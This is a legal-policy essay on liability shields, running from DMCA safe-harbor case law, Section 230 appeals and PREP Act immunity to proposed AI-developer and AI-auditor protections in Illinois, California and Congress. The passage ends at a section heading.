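The media company Viacom sued YouTube in 2007 for more than $1 billion. YouTube's staff had estimated that 75 to 80 percent of its video streams contained copyrighted material. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that such general awareness was not enough to remove a host's protection. A host can promptly remove only material it can identify, and a duty triggered by general awareness would force it to search its site, contrary to Section 512(m).

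The court therefore tied both kinds of knowledge to specific material. A host has actual knowledge if it knew a particular clip was infringing, and red flag knowledge if it knew facts that would have made the infringement obvious to a reasonable person. The judges accepted that a host could also lose protection through willful blindness, or deliberately avoiding the truth, but only about specific infringements. They sent the case back because some internal emails had discussed particular clips. The trial judge ruled for YouTube again, and the companies settled in 2014.

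The same court also read "right and ability to control" narrowly, requiring "something more" than the ability to remove material, but here it had good reason. Every host that obeys takedown notices has that ability. If it counted as control, a host that profited from infringing clips could lose protection because it could do what the statute required.

Record companies invoked the red flag rule against the video site Vimeo, whose employees had watched and sometimes praised user videos set to well-known songs. In 2016 the Second Circuit held that Vimeo did not lose its protection merely because an employee had seen a video that played a recognizable song throughout. The employee might have been checking something else, and could not be expected to know whether the user had a license or a claim to fair use, the rule that permits some unlicensed copying. When the case returned, the court ruled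 for Vimeo again in January 2025, more than 15 years after the suit began. It found that the record companies had not shown that any infringement was obvious to the employees who saw it.

Few situations would meet this test unless the user came close to confessing. In 2020, five years before the final Vimeo ruling, the U.S. Copyright Office complained that the standard "almost requires a user to 'fess up'", as quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020).

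### The Copyright Office's verdict

Congress designed the copyright safe harbors to give services and owners "strong incentives" to cooperate against infringement, according to *Copyright Office Releases Report on Section 512* (2020). The Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, concluded after several years of work on the report that the system had become unbalanced, and that courts' readings of the knowledge conditions "may be narrower than Congress initially intended" (quoted in *US Copyright Office Issues Long Awaited Report on the DMCA Safe Harbors*). It recommended action in twelve areas. The U.S. Copyright Office (2020) later picked out the most useful changes, and first asked Congress to clarify how red flag knowledge differs from actual knowledge.

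Part of the Copyright Office's reasoning is weak. It treated copyright owners' nearly uniform dissatisfaction as a sign that the statute was missing some of its goals, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Copyright Office Weighs in on "Unbalanced" DMCA Safe Harbor System*. But owners gave something up in the 1998 compromise, so they would have reason to complain even if it worked as Congress intended.

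The Office's reading of the text also drew criticism. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The US Copyright Office Section 512 Study* (2020), the Office would let general knowledge count as a red flag, and it treats the no-monitoring rule as protecting users' privacy, not services. Section 512(m), which contains the rule, is headed "Protection of privacy", but the rule applies whether or not anyone's privacy is at stake.

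A 1998 House committee report is better evidence of what Congress meant. Its example of a red flag was a directory that linked to sites with words like "pirate" or "bootleg" in their addresses, where a brief and casual look would reveal the infringement. The example does not show that *Viacom* was wrong, because the person running the directory had looked at particular sites. But it suggests that Congress expected obvious signs to count without a legal analysis of each song, which is hard to reconcile with the Vimeo rulings. The claim that courts departed from Congress's intent is therefore fairly strong for Vimeo and unproven for *Viacom*.

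### Cutting off repeat infringers

Congress did not define "repeat infringer" or "appropriate circumstances". In *BMG v. Cox* (2018), the access provider Cox Communications argued that a repeat infringer is someone whom a court has found liable more than once. The Fourth Circuit disagreed. Copyright owners rarely sue individual subscribers, so under Cox's reading the condition would almost never have required a provider to terminate anyone's account.

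Cox had a 13-step policy for repeat infringers, from polite warnings to termination. The judges compared this policy with what Cox's employees did. Internal emails showed that they routinely reinstated known infringers to keep the revenue, according to Mass Law Blog's *Why Bother With the DMCA?* (2026). During 2013 and 2014, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The Fourth Circuit held that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy, so Cox lost the safe harbor.

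The same condition was easy for a small company to meet. Also in 2018, the Ninth Circuit accepted an unwritten policy from Motherless.com, a pornography site run largely by one man. The Copyright Office proposed requiring, at a minimum, a clear, documented and public policy. That rule would have been simple to enforce, but it would not have caught Cox, which had a written policy and ignored it.

### Cox v. Sony: protection from a liability that shrank

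Sony and other record companies then sued Cox over the same period, during which they had sent it more than 163,000 notices about subscribers' file-sharing. A jury awarded them $1 billion for 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit rejected vicarious liability, because subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed, and ordered a new trial on damages. It upheld the finding of contributory infringement because Cox had kept serving customers it expected to infringe again.

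On March 25, 2026, all nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas's opinion for seven of them, which Ochoa quotes at length, holds that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing some customers will infringe is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the provider "induced the infringement" or that the service was "tailored to that infringement", meaning that it had no substantial lawful use. Both tests came from earlier Supreme Court cases, about video recorders in 1984 and file-sharing software in 2005. Cox met neither test, because it had warned, suspended and sometimes terminated infringing subscribers, and internet access has many lawful uses.

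Sony argued that Congress must have assumed in 1998 that access providers could be liable, since it would otherwise have had no reason to protect them. Thomas answered that the Act "merely creates new defenses from liability", citing Section 512(l).

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, but for a narrower reason. She would have left open liability for aiding and abetting. She found Cox not liable on that theory because a notice identified only an internet connection, and the infringer might be any member of a household, a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password, or anyone in a university dormitory. She objected that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", because access providers no longer face a realistic risk of secondary liability whatever they know about their users. Mass Law Blog reports that Cox's own lawyer conceded at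 oral argument that the safe harbor would not "do anything at all" under such a rule.

Defenders of the majority reply that a legislature can sensibly protect people from a liability that may never arise. *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes the safe harbor as a hedge against judges expanding a doctrine they had invented. *Getting Online Copyright Right*, a law review essay, similarly calls it a floor that gave services some security while courts worked out the rules. The defenders are right that the Court did not misread Section 512. But Congress also wanted services to cooperate, and a service that is not liable even without the safe harbor has no reason to meet its conditions.

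"Obsolescence" is too strong a word for hosts, because they can still face direct and vicarious claims, which do not require intent. Ochoa expects them to keep answering takedown notices for that reason. IPWatchdog's *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (2026) also denies that the ruling dismantled the cooperative system. The ruling weakens that system most for access providers, whose main obligation was the repeat-infringer policy.

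Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office, told senators that the decision had left a "hole in the law" that Congress might need to fill (ARL, *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*, 2026). Congress could write contributory infringement into the copyright statute, but President Trump is unlikely to back that, according to Complete Music Update (2026). Members of both chambers have instead introduced bills that would let courts order access providers to block foreign piracy sites (Law360, *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*). Congress could also make some of the safe harbor's conditions mandatory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). A direct duty still applies if courts later narrow the liability that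 used to encourage the same conduct.

### Illinois SB 3444: protection for publishing

AI bills that protect developers who meet certain conditions also depend on the threat of liability. If courts decide that developers are rarely responsible for their customers' crimes, as the Buffalo ruling suggests, a developer loses little by ignoring the conditions.

The boldest of these bills is Illinois SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed on February 4, 2026. It covers only "critical harms", such as those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer "shall not be held liable" for such a harm if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and met two other conditions. The developer must have posted a safety and security protocol and "adhered to" it "prior to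 the release of the frontier model", and must have posted a transparency report at release summarizing its risk assessments.

A developer could meet these conditions without becoming any safer. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor a deployed model, but the adherence clause covers only conduct before release. A judge could conclude that a developer that stopped monitoring the day after release kept its protection, unless the plaintiff proved recklessness. The protocol must also cover testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity, but the bill sets no minimum for any of them, so a developer that followed a weak plan would qualify. Developers could redact whatever they considered necessary to protect proprietary information, without giving reasons.

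Neither publishing condition applies if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" between the new model and one it has already evaluated. That clause gives the developer's own forecast the most weight for the models that turn out to be surprising. Other clauses treat a developer as compliant if it has a similar protocol and agrees to the European Union's safety code, or if it complies with another state's "substantially similar" framework. OpenAI signed the European code in 2025, and large developers already have to comply with California's SB 53, so such companies would get the shield largely for things they were already doing.

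OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes this as a shift from resisting restrictive bills to backing one that critics call unusually permissive. The best argument for the bill is that publication gives regulators and researchers something to examine before a disaster, while a negligence suit does so only afterward. This argument has weakened since states began requiring publication without offering anything in return.

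The bill did not get out of committee that spring. Senators extended its deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 instead. Besides the published safety framework, that law requires large developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Outside audits begin in 2028. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

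### California SB 813: protection for passing an audit

California's SB 813 lost most of the liability protection it first offered developers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Jerry McNerney's original 2025 proposal would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and certification would have given a developer an affirmative defense to some claims. By May 2025, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the defense had become a "rebuttable presumption" that a certified developer had used reasonable care.

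The change was substantial. An affirmative defense lets the developer win once it proves that it was certified and that the claim falls within the defense. A presumption of reasonable care can be overcome with evidence of carelessness, which a plaintiff suing for negligence has to produce anyway. California law also recognizes a weak kind of presumption that drops out of the case once the other side offers enough contrary evidence. If judges had treated the certification presumption as that kind, it would have given developers very little protection at trial.

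Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored the bill, and AI safety groups supported it. Technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The presumption had been removed from the bill by then, but in August 2026 the software industry group BSA still objected that a state scheme was premature and lacked safeguards to ensure the private verifiers were competent.

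Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop, by January 1, 2028, the criteria for designating independent verification organizations, licensed outside bodies that would assess AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. An audit done to an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. Judges would probably have reached the same result without the clause. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that lost their cargo in a storm because they had no working radios, the Second Circuit held that following an industry's usual practice does not prove reasonable care.

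The clause also favors neither party. It makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant whatever the auditor found, so a victim could use an unfavorable audit to show that the developer had been warned. McNerney called the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for outside assessments (Sen. McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), and it may well build up a profession of AI auditors, but it gives developers little protection from liability.

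Dropping the defense also avoided a conflict of interest. IVOs will earn fees from the developers they assess. The law forbids tying payment to the result, but a developer can still choose the verifier it expects to be lenient. If certification decided lawsuits, developers would have much more reason to choose a lenient verifier.

### The federal RISE Act: protection for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from suits over errors their products make when a doctor, lawyer, engineer or other licensed professional uses them to serve a client. In exchange, developers would have to publish a model card, which describes how the system was trained and tested, and a model specification, the written instructions that shape its behavior. They would also have to tell professionals about known limitations,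 and update all of this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious failure. The Act would not protect reckless or willful misconduct.

This disclosure condition is better designed than the one in SB 3444. Developers can withhold trade secrets only if the secrets are unrelated to safety, and only with a written justification. The update rule also continues the obligation after release, when most users discover a product's faults. The information goes to someone who can act on it, such as a doctor who can check certain scans after learning that the system misreads them.

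Lummis argued that professionals should remain responsible for the advice they give. Hamid Ekbia, a professor at Syracuse University, objected that the bill left professionals with most of the risk and required little of developers beyond technical documents. His objection is strongest when the professional could not have caught the error. A warning that a model sometimes invents facts does not help a doctor tell which facts it invented, and the patient would have no claim against the company best placed to fix the model. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

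### Conditions a judge can check and conditions a judge must weigh

A judge can usually tell from a website archive whether a developer published a report. Deciding whether the report was adequate takes expert witnesses and probably a trial. Developers therefore prefer conditions like publication, which let them know in advance whether they are protected. Both kinds of condition can become ineffective, but in different ways.

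| Condition | Example | What the judge decides | How it can lose its force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering | Section 512's agent for complaints | Whether the agent was in the official directory | A careless service loses protection over paperwork, while a harmful one that files on time keeps it |
| Publishing | SB 3444's transparency report | Whether it was online at release | Redactions, or an exemption for models "similar" to an old one |
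| Following one's own plan | Cox's 13-step policy | Whether employees did what the plan required | The company writes a plan too vague to break |
| Not knowing of a specific harm | Red flag knowledge | What employees knew about particular material | Courts demand more and more specific knowledge |
| Not being reckless | SB 3444 and the RISE Act | Whether the company disregarded a serious risk | Staff avoid writing down their worries, or only executives' knowledge counts |

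Conditions that a court must weigh can also be applied too strictly. After a disaster, a jury may find almost any safety plan inadequate because it did not prevent the disaster, and the developer then loses the shield in the case where it most wanted one. If a developer expects this, the condition gives it little reason to spend more on safety.

A drafter can reduce both problems by having someone judge whether the safety plan is adequate before harm occurs. An outside auditor could review the plan before release and later check whether the developer followed it. A court would then need to decide only whether the audit took place, whether the auditor was independent, and whether the developer fixed the problems the auditor found. The last question matters most, because Cox also had a process that identified the problem, and its employees chose to ignore it.

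The condition must also require more than other laws already do. A shield offered to Illinois developers in 2028 in return for an annual audit would reward them for obeying SB 315. The shield could instead require them to correct serious findings by a deadline and give injured people access to the unredacted audit. Because SB 315 would still require the audits, developers would have to continue them even if a later court decided, as in *Cox*, that they had little liability to fear.

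## Deciding which lawsuits are barred, and at what stage

A developer that meets every condition of a liability shield still has to persuade a judge to apply it. If the judge wrongly refuses, the developer may have to hand over documents, sit through testimony and go to trial before an appeals court reviews the decision. A statute can prevent this by granting immunity from suit instead of a defense to liability. For years most judges called Section 230 an "immunity" without settling which kind of protection it provided. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that it was only a defense to liability.

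### When an appeal can come before the trial

In federal court a party normally gets one appeal, after the final judgment, so that it cannot stop the case every time it loses a motion. But a trial judge can certify an unsettled legal question for immediate appeal, and the appeals court can then choose whether to take it. Some rulings also count as final while the case continues, under the collateral order doctrine, which the Supreme Court created in 1949. To qualify, a ruling must conclusively settle a disputed question that is important and completely separate from the merits, and an appeal after the judgment must come too late to be of use.

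Most disputes are about whether a later appeal could fix the mistake. An appeals court can cancel a wrongful damages award a year later, but it cannot undo a trial that a foreign government should never have faced. Almost any defendant seeking early dismissal can claim a right not to stand trial, though, and the Supreme Court has told judges to be suspicious of such claims because an immediate appeal costs the other side time and money.

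In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court gave judges a quicker way to sort these cases in *GEO Group v. Menocal*. GEO, a private company, runs an immigration detention center in Aurora, Colorado, under a federal contract. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, sued over two policies. One required detainees to clean common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. The other was a program that paid $1 a day for other work. GEO argued that the government had directed these policies, relying on *Yearsley* (1940), in which the Court protected a contractor whose authorized work on the Missouri River had washed away part of a farm. The trial judge found that GEO had devised the work rules itself, and GEO appealed immediately.

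All nine justices agreed that GEO had to wait to appeal. Justice Kagan wrote that a defendant raising a defense to liability argues that it obeyed the law, while immunity protects even unlawful conduct. *Yearsley* protection is a defense because a contractor loses it by exceeding its authority. Justice Alito agreed with the result but called the test oversimplified. He pointed out that government officials can appeal at once when a judge denies them qualified immunity, even though that immunity often depends on whether they broke the law. He would ask whether making the defendant wait would damage an important public interest, such as the separation of powers.

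### California v. Meta

Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the trial judge in the federal social media addiction suits, reviewed the features that plaintiffs complained about and held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but not others. Meta asked her to certify her ruling on the first group of claims for appeal, and she refused. When she ruled similarly on suits by states, school districts and local governments, Meta appealed without asking her again, arguing that the collateral order doctrine gave it the right to. TikTok joined the appeal.

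In the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for a unanimous panel that the court had no power to hear the appeal. She reasoned that a right to avoid trial normally has to be explicit, and that Section 230 does not contain an explicit one. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have decided the point, had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

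Meta relied mainly on a two-part provision in Section 230. Where a state or local law conflicts with the section, "no cause of action may be brought" under that law and "no liability may be imposed". Meta argued that because the second half already rules out liability, the first half must rule out the lawsuit itself. Nguyen read the provision as an ordinary preemption clause and gave each half a separate meaning. "Cause of action" might cover suits seeking an injunction rather than money, and "liability" might cover penalties that a state agency imposes without going to court. She added that Congress sometimes repeats itself to be safe.

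Another point, which she did not mention, supports her result. The sentence applies only to state and local law, but Section 230 also protects websites from federal claims, such as the terrorism claim against Google and the housing discrimination claim against Roommates.com. If the sentence created immunity from suit, a website could avoid trial on a state claim but still face one on a federal claim over the same post, a difference Congress had no obvious reason to want.

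An older case from her own court points the other way. The 1994 law on light aircraft provides that no civil action over certain old planes "may be brought" against the manufacturer. In *Estate of Kennedy v. Bell Helicopter* (2002), the Ninth Circuit held that these words gave manufacturers a right not to stand trial and let them appeal immediately. The Third Circuit disagreed in 2006. Nguyen did not discuss either case. The Supreme Court has tightened the collateral order doctrine since 2002, so the aircraft ruling may not survive, but it shows that a panel of judges can read "may be brought" as a protection from trial.

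The drafting history helps neither side much. Nguyen noted that the House bill had only preserved state laws consistent with Section 230. House and Senate negotiators added the sentence about causes of action, and their report, excerpted in *47 USC 230's Legislative History* on Eric Goldman's blog, called their changes "minor modifications". Nguyen thought it would be surprising if a minor modification had created immunity from suit. But the negotiators also deleted the ban on regulation by the Federal Communications Commission, one of the bill's two main selling points, so the word "minor" is weak evidence that a change had little effect.

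Nguyen also used *Menocal*, writing that Section 230 "merely renders certain conduct lawful", which makes it a defense rather than an immunity under Kagan's test. The fit is imperfect, because when AOL left up the posts about Kenneth Zeran, it did not have to argue that it had behaved properly, only that the law could not treat it as the publisher. Kagan allowed for such cases in a footnote, which says that some defenses do not depend on the merits but still fall short of immunity because they do not serve a weighty enough public purpose. Section 230 arguably belongs in that category. The outcome would be the same, but it would then depend on how much weight judges give to the statute's purpose, and critics have attacked the ruling on that point.

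### The objections to the ruling

Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues against the ruling for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. She says the judges treated part of the statute as redundant when they could have given it meaning. This is only partly right, because Nguyen did suggest a separate function for each phrase before she fell back on treating part of the statute as redundant.

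Cope's more serious charge is that the panel did not discuss *Roommates.com*, in which a larger panel of the same court had written that Section 230 must protect websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". Nguyen cited the case several times but did not address that passage. She would have had to follow it if it had been part of what the larger panel decided, but it probably was not. The website had won in the trial court, so nobody had asked whether a website that loses there can appeal at once. The passage explained why judges should resolve close cases in the website's favor.

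EFF also faults the judges for ignoring the public interest in free speech online. Nguyen listed the interests that have justified immediate appeals, nearly all of which concern governments and their officials, and noted that Meta had identified no constitutional interest of its own. But she did not discuss what the ruling would mean for a community message board or a local internet provider, the defendants for whom the cost of a lawsuit matters most.

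Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that Nguyen got the history wrong. It cites Kosseff, who wrote that the negotiators' added sentence clarified "the intention to preempt litigation". But Nguyen read the sentence in roughly the same way, as preempting claims under state law. Techdirt's evidence from other courts is not much stronger. It quotes a Fourth Circuit opinion that compared Section 230 with immunity from suit, but the website in that case had already won a dismissal. Techdirt concedes that no court had squarely held that a website can appeal immediately.

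Its main complaint is about cost. Roommates.com lost its protection in 2008 and spent four more years in litigation before it won. The case fairly illustrates what a lawsuit costs, but an immediate appeal would not have helped, because the appeals court had taken the protection away. Trial judges can still dismiss claims under Section 230 at the outset, as Gonzalez Rogers did with some of those against Meta. The ruling affects defendants when a trial judge refuses to dismiss. That can be expensive for small websites, many of which would settle rather than pay for a trial before they could appeal.

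Allowing immediate appeals would also have a drawback, because it could delay plaintiffs' trials. Meta filed its appeal in 2024 and got a decision in August 2026. If it had won the right to appeal immediately, it would have had a strong argument for pausing the trial until the appeal was decided, and so would every later defendant. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) points out that the judges left the merits undecided, so Meta can still argue on appeal from a final judgment that Section 230 barred the claims.

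### Writing the stage into the statute

Nguyen gave two examples of Congress unmistakably granting immunity from suit. Together with the aircraft law, they are a fair guide to which wording grants it.

| Statute | Words that protect the defendant | Immediate appeal if a judge refuses protection |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | "No cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" | No, in the Ninth and Tenth Circuits |
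| 1994 light aircraft law | No civil action "may be brought" | Yes in the Ninth Circuit (2002), no in the Third (2006) |
| Antitrust law for charities that issue gift annuities | "immunity from suit", including freedom from the "cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial" | Yes, in the Fifth Circuit (1998) |
| PREP Act of 2005, for emergency medical products | "immune from suit and liability" | Yes, in the Ninth Circuit (2023) |

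Illinois SB 3444 provided that a developer "shall not be held liable", and federal courts would almost certainly treat that wording as a defense. The collateral order doctrine is an interpretation of a federal statute, so it would not apply in state court, where the state's own rules would decide when a developer could appeal. A legislature that wants to spare developers the early expense without letting them stop every case could order judges to rule on the shield before the parties exchange documents. A small developer would then avoid most of the cost of a weak claim, and a plaintiff with a good claim would lose a few months instead of two years.

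### The phrase in the PREP Act

The wording of a shield also determines which lawsuits it stops. Congress passed the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act in December 2005, when officials feared a bird flu pandemic and vaccine makers wanted protection before preparing for one. The Act bars all claims over losses "caused by, arising out of, relating to, or resulting from" the use of an emergency medical product, or "countermeasure." It protects manufacturers, distributors, the people who plan vaccination programs and those who give the injections.

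The Act has no effect until the Secretary of Health and Human Services declares an emergency. The Secretary did so for COVID-19 on March 17, 2020, in a declaration covering nearly every drug, test, device and vaccine used against the disease. The Secretary also interpreted "relating to" broadly. The declaration's examples of barred claims included one by a person who slips and falls at a busy vaccination site and blames poor crowd control.

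There is reasonable evidence that Congress was trying to encourage the development and deployment of such products in a crisis. Judge Michelle Friedland described the aim this way in the Ninth Circuit's *Hampton v. State of California* (2023). The Act also directs the Secretary, before declaring an emergency, to consider whether it is desirable to encourage a product's development, manufacture, distribution and use. The obvious beneficiary is a company that might have to vaccinate a whole country quickly, with little time for testing.

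### Nursing homes, prisons and products nobody used

The first wave of lawsuits came from families of nursing home residents who had died of COVID-19. They sued the homes in state courts, mostly for failing to control infection. The homes answered that infection control consists largely of masks and tests, which the PREP Act covers. They moved the cases to federal court, arguing that the Act had replaced the state claims with a federal one.

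In *Maglioli v. Alliance HC Holdings* (2021), which concerned two New Jersey homes, the Third Circuit sent the families back to state court. The PREP Act creates a single federal claim, for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and the families had alleged negligence. The court left New Jersey judges to decide whether the Act barred the negligence claims. The Ninth Circuit did the same in 2022 in a case that included an allegation of willful misconduct. It rejected the contrary view of the department that administers the Act, according to *Ninth Circuit Decision Raises Questions About Whether the PREP Act Prescribes Complete Preemption* (Edwards and Drosick, 2022), a note by two lawyers at a firm that defends companies.

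These rulings decided only where the cases would be heard. *Hampton* came closer to the question the nursing homes had raised. In May 2020 California officials moved 122 inmates from a prison with a severe outbreak to San Quentin, which had no known cases. Most of them had not been tested in more than three weeks. The virus then infected over 2,000 people at San Quentin and killed more than 25 inmates and a guard. Michael Hampton, a 62-year-old inmate, was one of the dead, and his widow sued.

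The officials claimed PREP Act immunity because her complaint was partly about testing. Friedland first held that they could appeal at once, since the Act makes them "immune from suit". She then ruled against them. The Act protects people only from claims over the use of a product that somebody "administered or used" during the emergency, and not giving someone a test is not a use. The officials also pointed to the tests they had given, but those were so old that they plausibly played no part in the decision to move anyone. A second clause limits immunity to losses that have "a causal relationship" with a product's use, and the old tests had none with Hampton's death.

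Excluding inaction from the shield fits the Act's purpose well. Nobody needs protection for leaving a test unused, and a shield for inaction would have rewarded the institutions that did least. A shortage is the one difficult case, because giving the only dose to one patient means withholding it from another, and a doctor whom the second patient could sue might hesitate to treat the first.

The Ninth Circuit's *Maney v. Brown* (2024) dealt with that situation across a whole state. Oregon at first gave prison officers priority for vaccines over most inmates. Inmates who caught COVID-19 sued Governor Kate Brown and the head of the state's health authority, alleging cruel and unusual punishment. The court held that "administration" of a vaccine includes deciding who gets it first when supplies are short, and that the Act protects policymakers as well as the people who give the shots. It also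 held that "all claims for loss" under federal and state law includes claims under the U.S. Constitution. A shield that Congress had designed for product suits thus blocked a civil rights claim against a governor, brought by inmates who had not received the vaccine.

### Vaccination without a parent's consent

Two state supreme courts have considered cases in which children received a COVID-19 vaccine against their families' wishes, and the courts disagree about which claims the Act still allows.

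In *Politella v. Windham Southeast School District* (2024), a father in Brattleboro, Vermont, had told the school not to give his six-year-old son the vaccine. At a school clinic in November 2021, staff put another child's name tag on the boy, and workers vaccinated him even though he protested that his father had said no. The Vermont Supreme Court dismissed the parents' suit. Although the boy should never have had the vaccine, it was a covered product, the defendants were covered persons, and the claims related to giving him the injection.

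In *Happel v. Guilford County Board of Education* (2025), a 14-year-old in North Carolina went to a school clinic for a COVID-19 test. When workers could not reach his mother by phone, they vaccinated him although he said he did not want the vaccine. The North Carolina Supreme Court held that the Act barred the claim for battery (unlawful touching) but let the mother and son pursue claims that the clinic had violated their rights under the state constitution. It read the Act's phrase "claims for loss", and the kinds of loss the Act lists, as covering only the injuries for which people bring tort claims. Two justices dissented, arguing that the Act's words do not allow an exception for constitutional claims.

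The dissenters made the stronger argument about the text. The Act defines loss as "any type of loss", and the list that follows only gives examples. *Happel* is also hard to reconcile with *Maney*, which reached the opposite result on the same language, although *Happel* concerned a state constitution and *Maney* the federal one. *Happel* is easier to defend as an attempt to keep the Act close to its purpose, since requiring clinics to respect a refusal does not make anyone less willing to develop or distribute a vaccine.

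The claim that the Vermont judges in *Politella* widened the Act beyond what Congress meant in 2005 is unproven. It has a little support in a companion section on compensation, which tells the Secretary to ensure that people offered a product learn that the program is voluntary, so Congress evidently expected people to have a choice. But Congress did not make consent a condition of immunity. It also limited the one exception, for willful misconduct, to death and serious physical injury, so a child who suffers neither has no claim under the Act, however deliberate the wrong. The judges applied a broad clause to a situation that Congress seems not to have thought through, and the parents lost because of the Act's wording.

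### Immunity for the organizations that check AI developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, copies about thirty consecutive words from the PREP Act's grant of immunity. The bill would require the largest frontier developers to hire an IVO, an outside verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and similar to those in California's SB 813. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks. Under Section 5(q), a licensed IVO would be "immune from suit and liability" for all claims over losses "caused by, arising out of, relating to, or resulting from" the materialization of such a risk in a model it had assessed.

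The bill does not extend this immunity to developers, so victims could still sue them. There is a decent argument for protecting the IVO. It would earn a fee for each assessment, and one missed danger could expose it to claims for thousands of deaths. Few insurers would cover that, and without insurance few competent firms would do the work, much as DuPont stopped selling polymer for implants. But the fee also gives the IVO a reason to be lenient, and the fear of a lawsuit is one of the few pressures on it to be strict.

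When Congress reuses language that courts have already interpreted, judges usually presume that it intended the same meaning. Under *Hampton*, an IVO that was denied immunity in federal court could therefore appeal before trial. If victims sued in state court, as they often would, *Maglioli* suggests that the IVO could not move the case to federal court merely by claiming immunity. Any early appeal would then depend on state rules, so the effect of "immune from suit" might differ between federal and state court.

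The limits that judges found in the PREP Act would be harder to apply to Section 5(q). *Hampton* depended on whether anyone had used a product, and Section 5(q) has no equivalent, because the model's disaster triggers immunity, not anything the IVO did. An IVO that skipped a crucial test would have the same protection as one that ran it badly. The bill also omits the PREP Act's requirement of a causal relationship, so "relating to" would have no obvious limit. If a developer sued its IVO for breach of contract after a disaster, the suit would relate to the disaster, and *Maney*'s reading of "all claims" suggests it would fail.

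Victims would have some ways to argue around the immunity. The bill does not define "loss", so a judge would have to choose between *Maney* and *Happel* with even less text to guide the choice. It protects "an IVO", whereas the PREP Act expressly covers employees and agents, so someone might sue the partner who signed the report. A subcontractor is to "stand in the place of" the IVO, but that phrase appears in a passage about obligations that does not mention immunity. The bill also defines an assessment as a review of the developer's safety framework and practices, while the immunity covers "a frontier model assessed by the IVO". If a developer released a new model between two reports, anyone the model harmed could argue that the IVO had never assessed it.

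### A definition written for vaccines

The only exception to the IVO's immunity is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, "as defined by" the PREP Act. Under that definition, a victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. Congress specified in 2005 that this standard is harder to meet than any standard of negligence or recklessness.

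The part about probability makes sense for a vaccine, where officials can compare the rate of side effects with the number of infections prevented. It works badly for rare disasters. Suppose an IVO learns that a model has a one-in-ten chance of helping somebody build a biological weapon, and conceals this to keep its client. Most people would call that willful misconduct. But the model probably won't help anyone build one, and its benefits will probably outweigh the harm, so on a literal reading the IVO's conduct doesn't meet the definition. A judge could avoid this result by multiplying the chance of the disaster by its size, but the definition is worded in terms of what is highly probable, not averages.

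The exception also doesn't cover property damage. A catastrophic risk under the bill includes more than $1 billion of damage with no injuries, for example from a cyberattack on banks. An IVO that had deliberately falsified its report could lose its license, and prosecutors might charge it with lying to the government, but it would be immune from every claim for that loss. The PREP Act has the same gap, but it matters less there because most harm from a vaccine is physical.

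The PREP Act paired its liability shield with a federal program to compensate people seriously injured by a covered product, though the program has a short filing deadline and has paid very few COVID-19 claims. Section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act takes away claims against the IVO without setting up a compensation fund for victims.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

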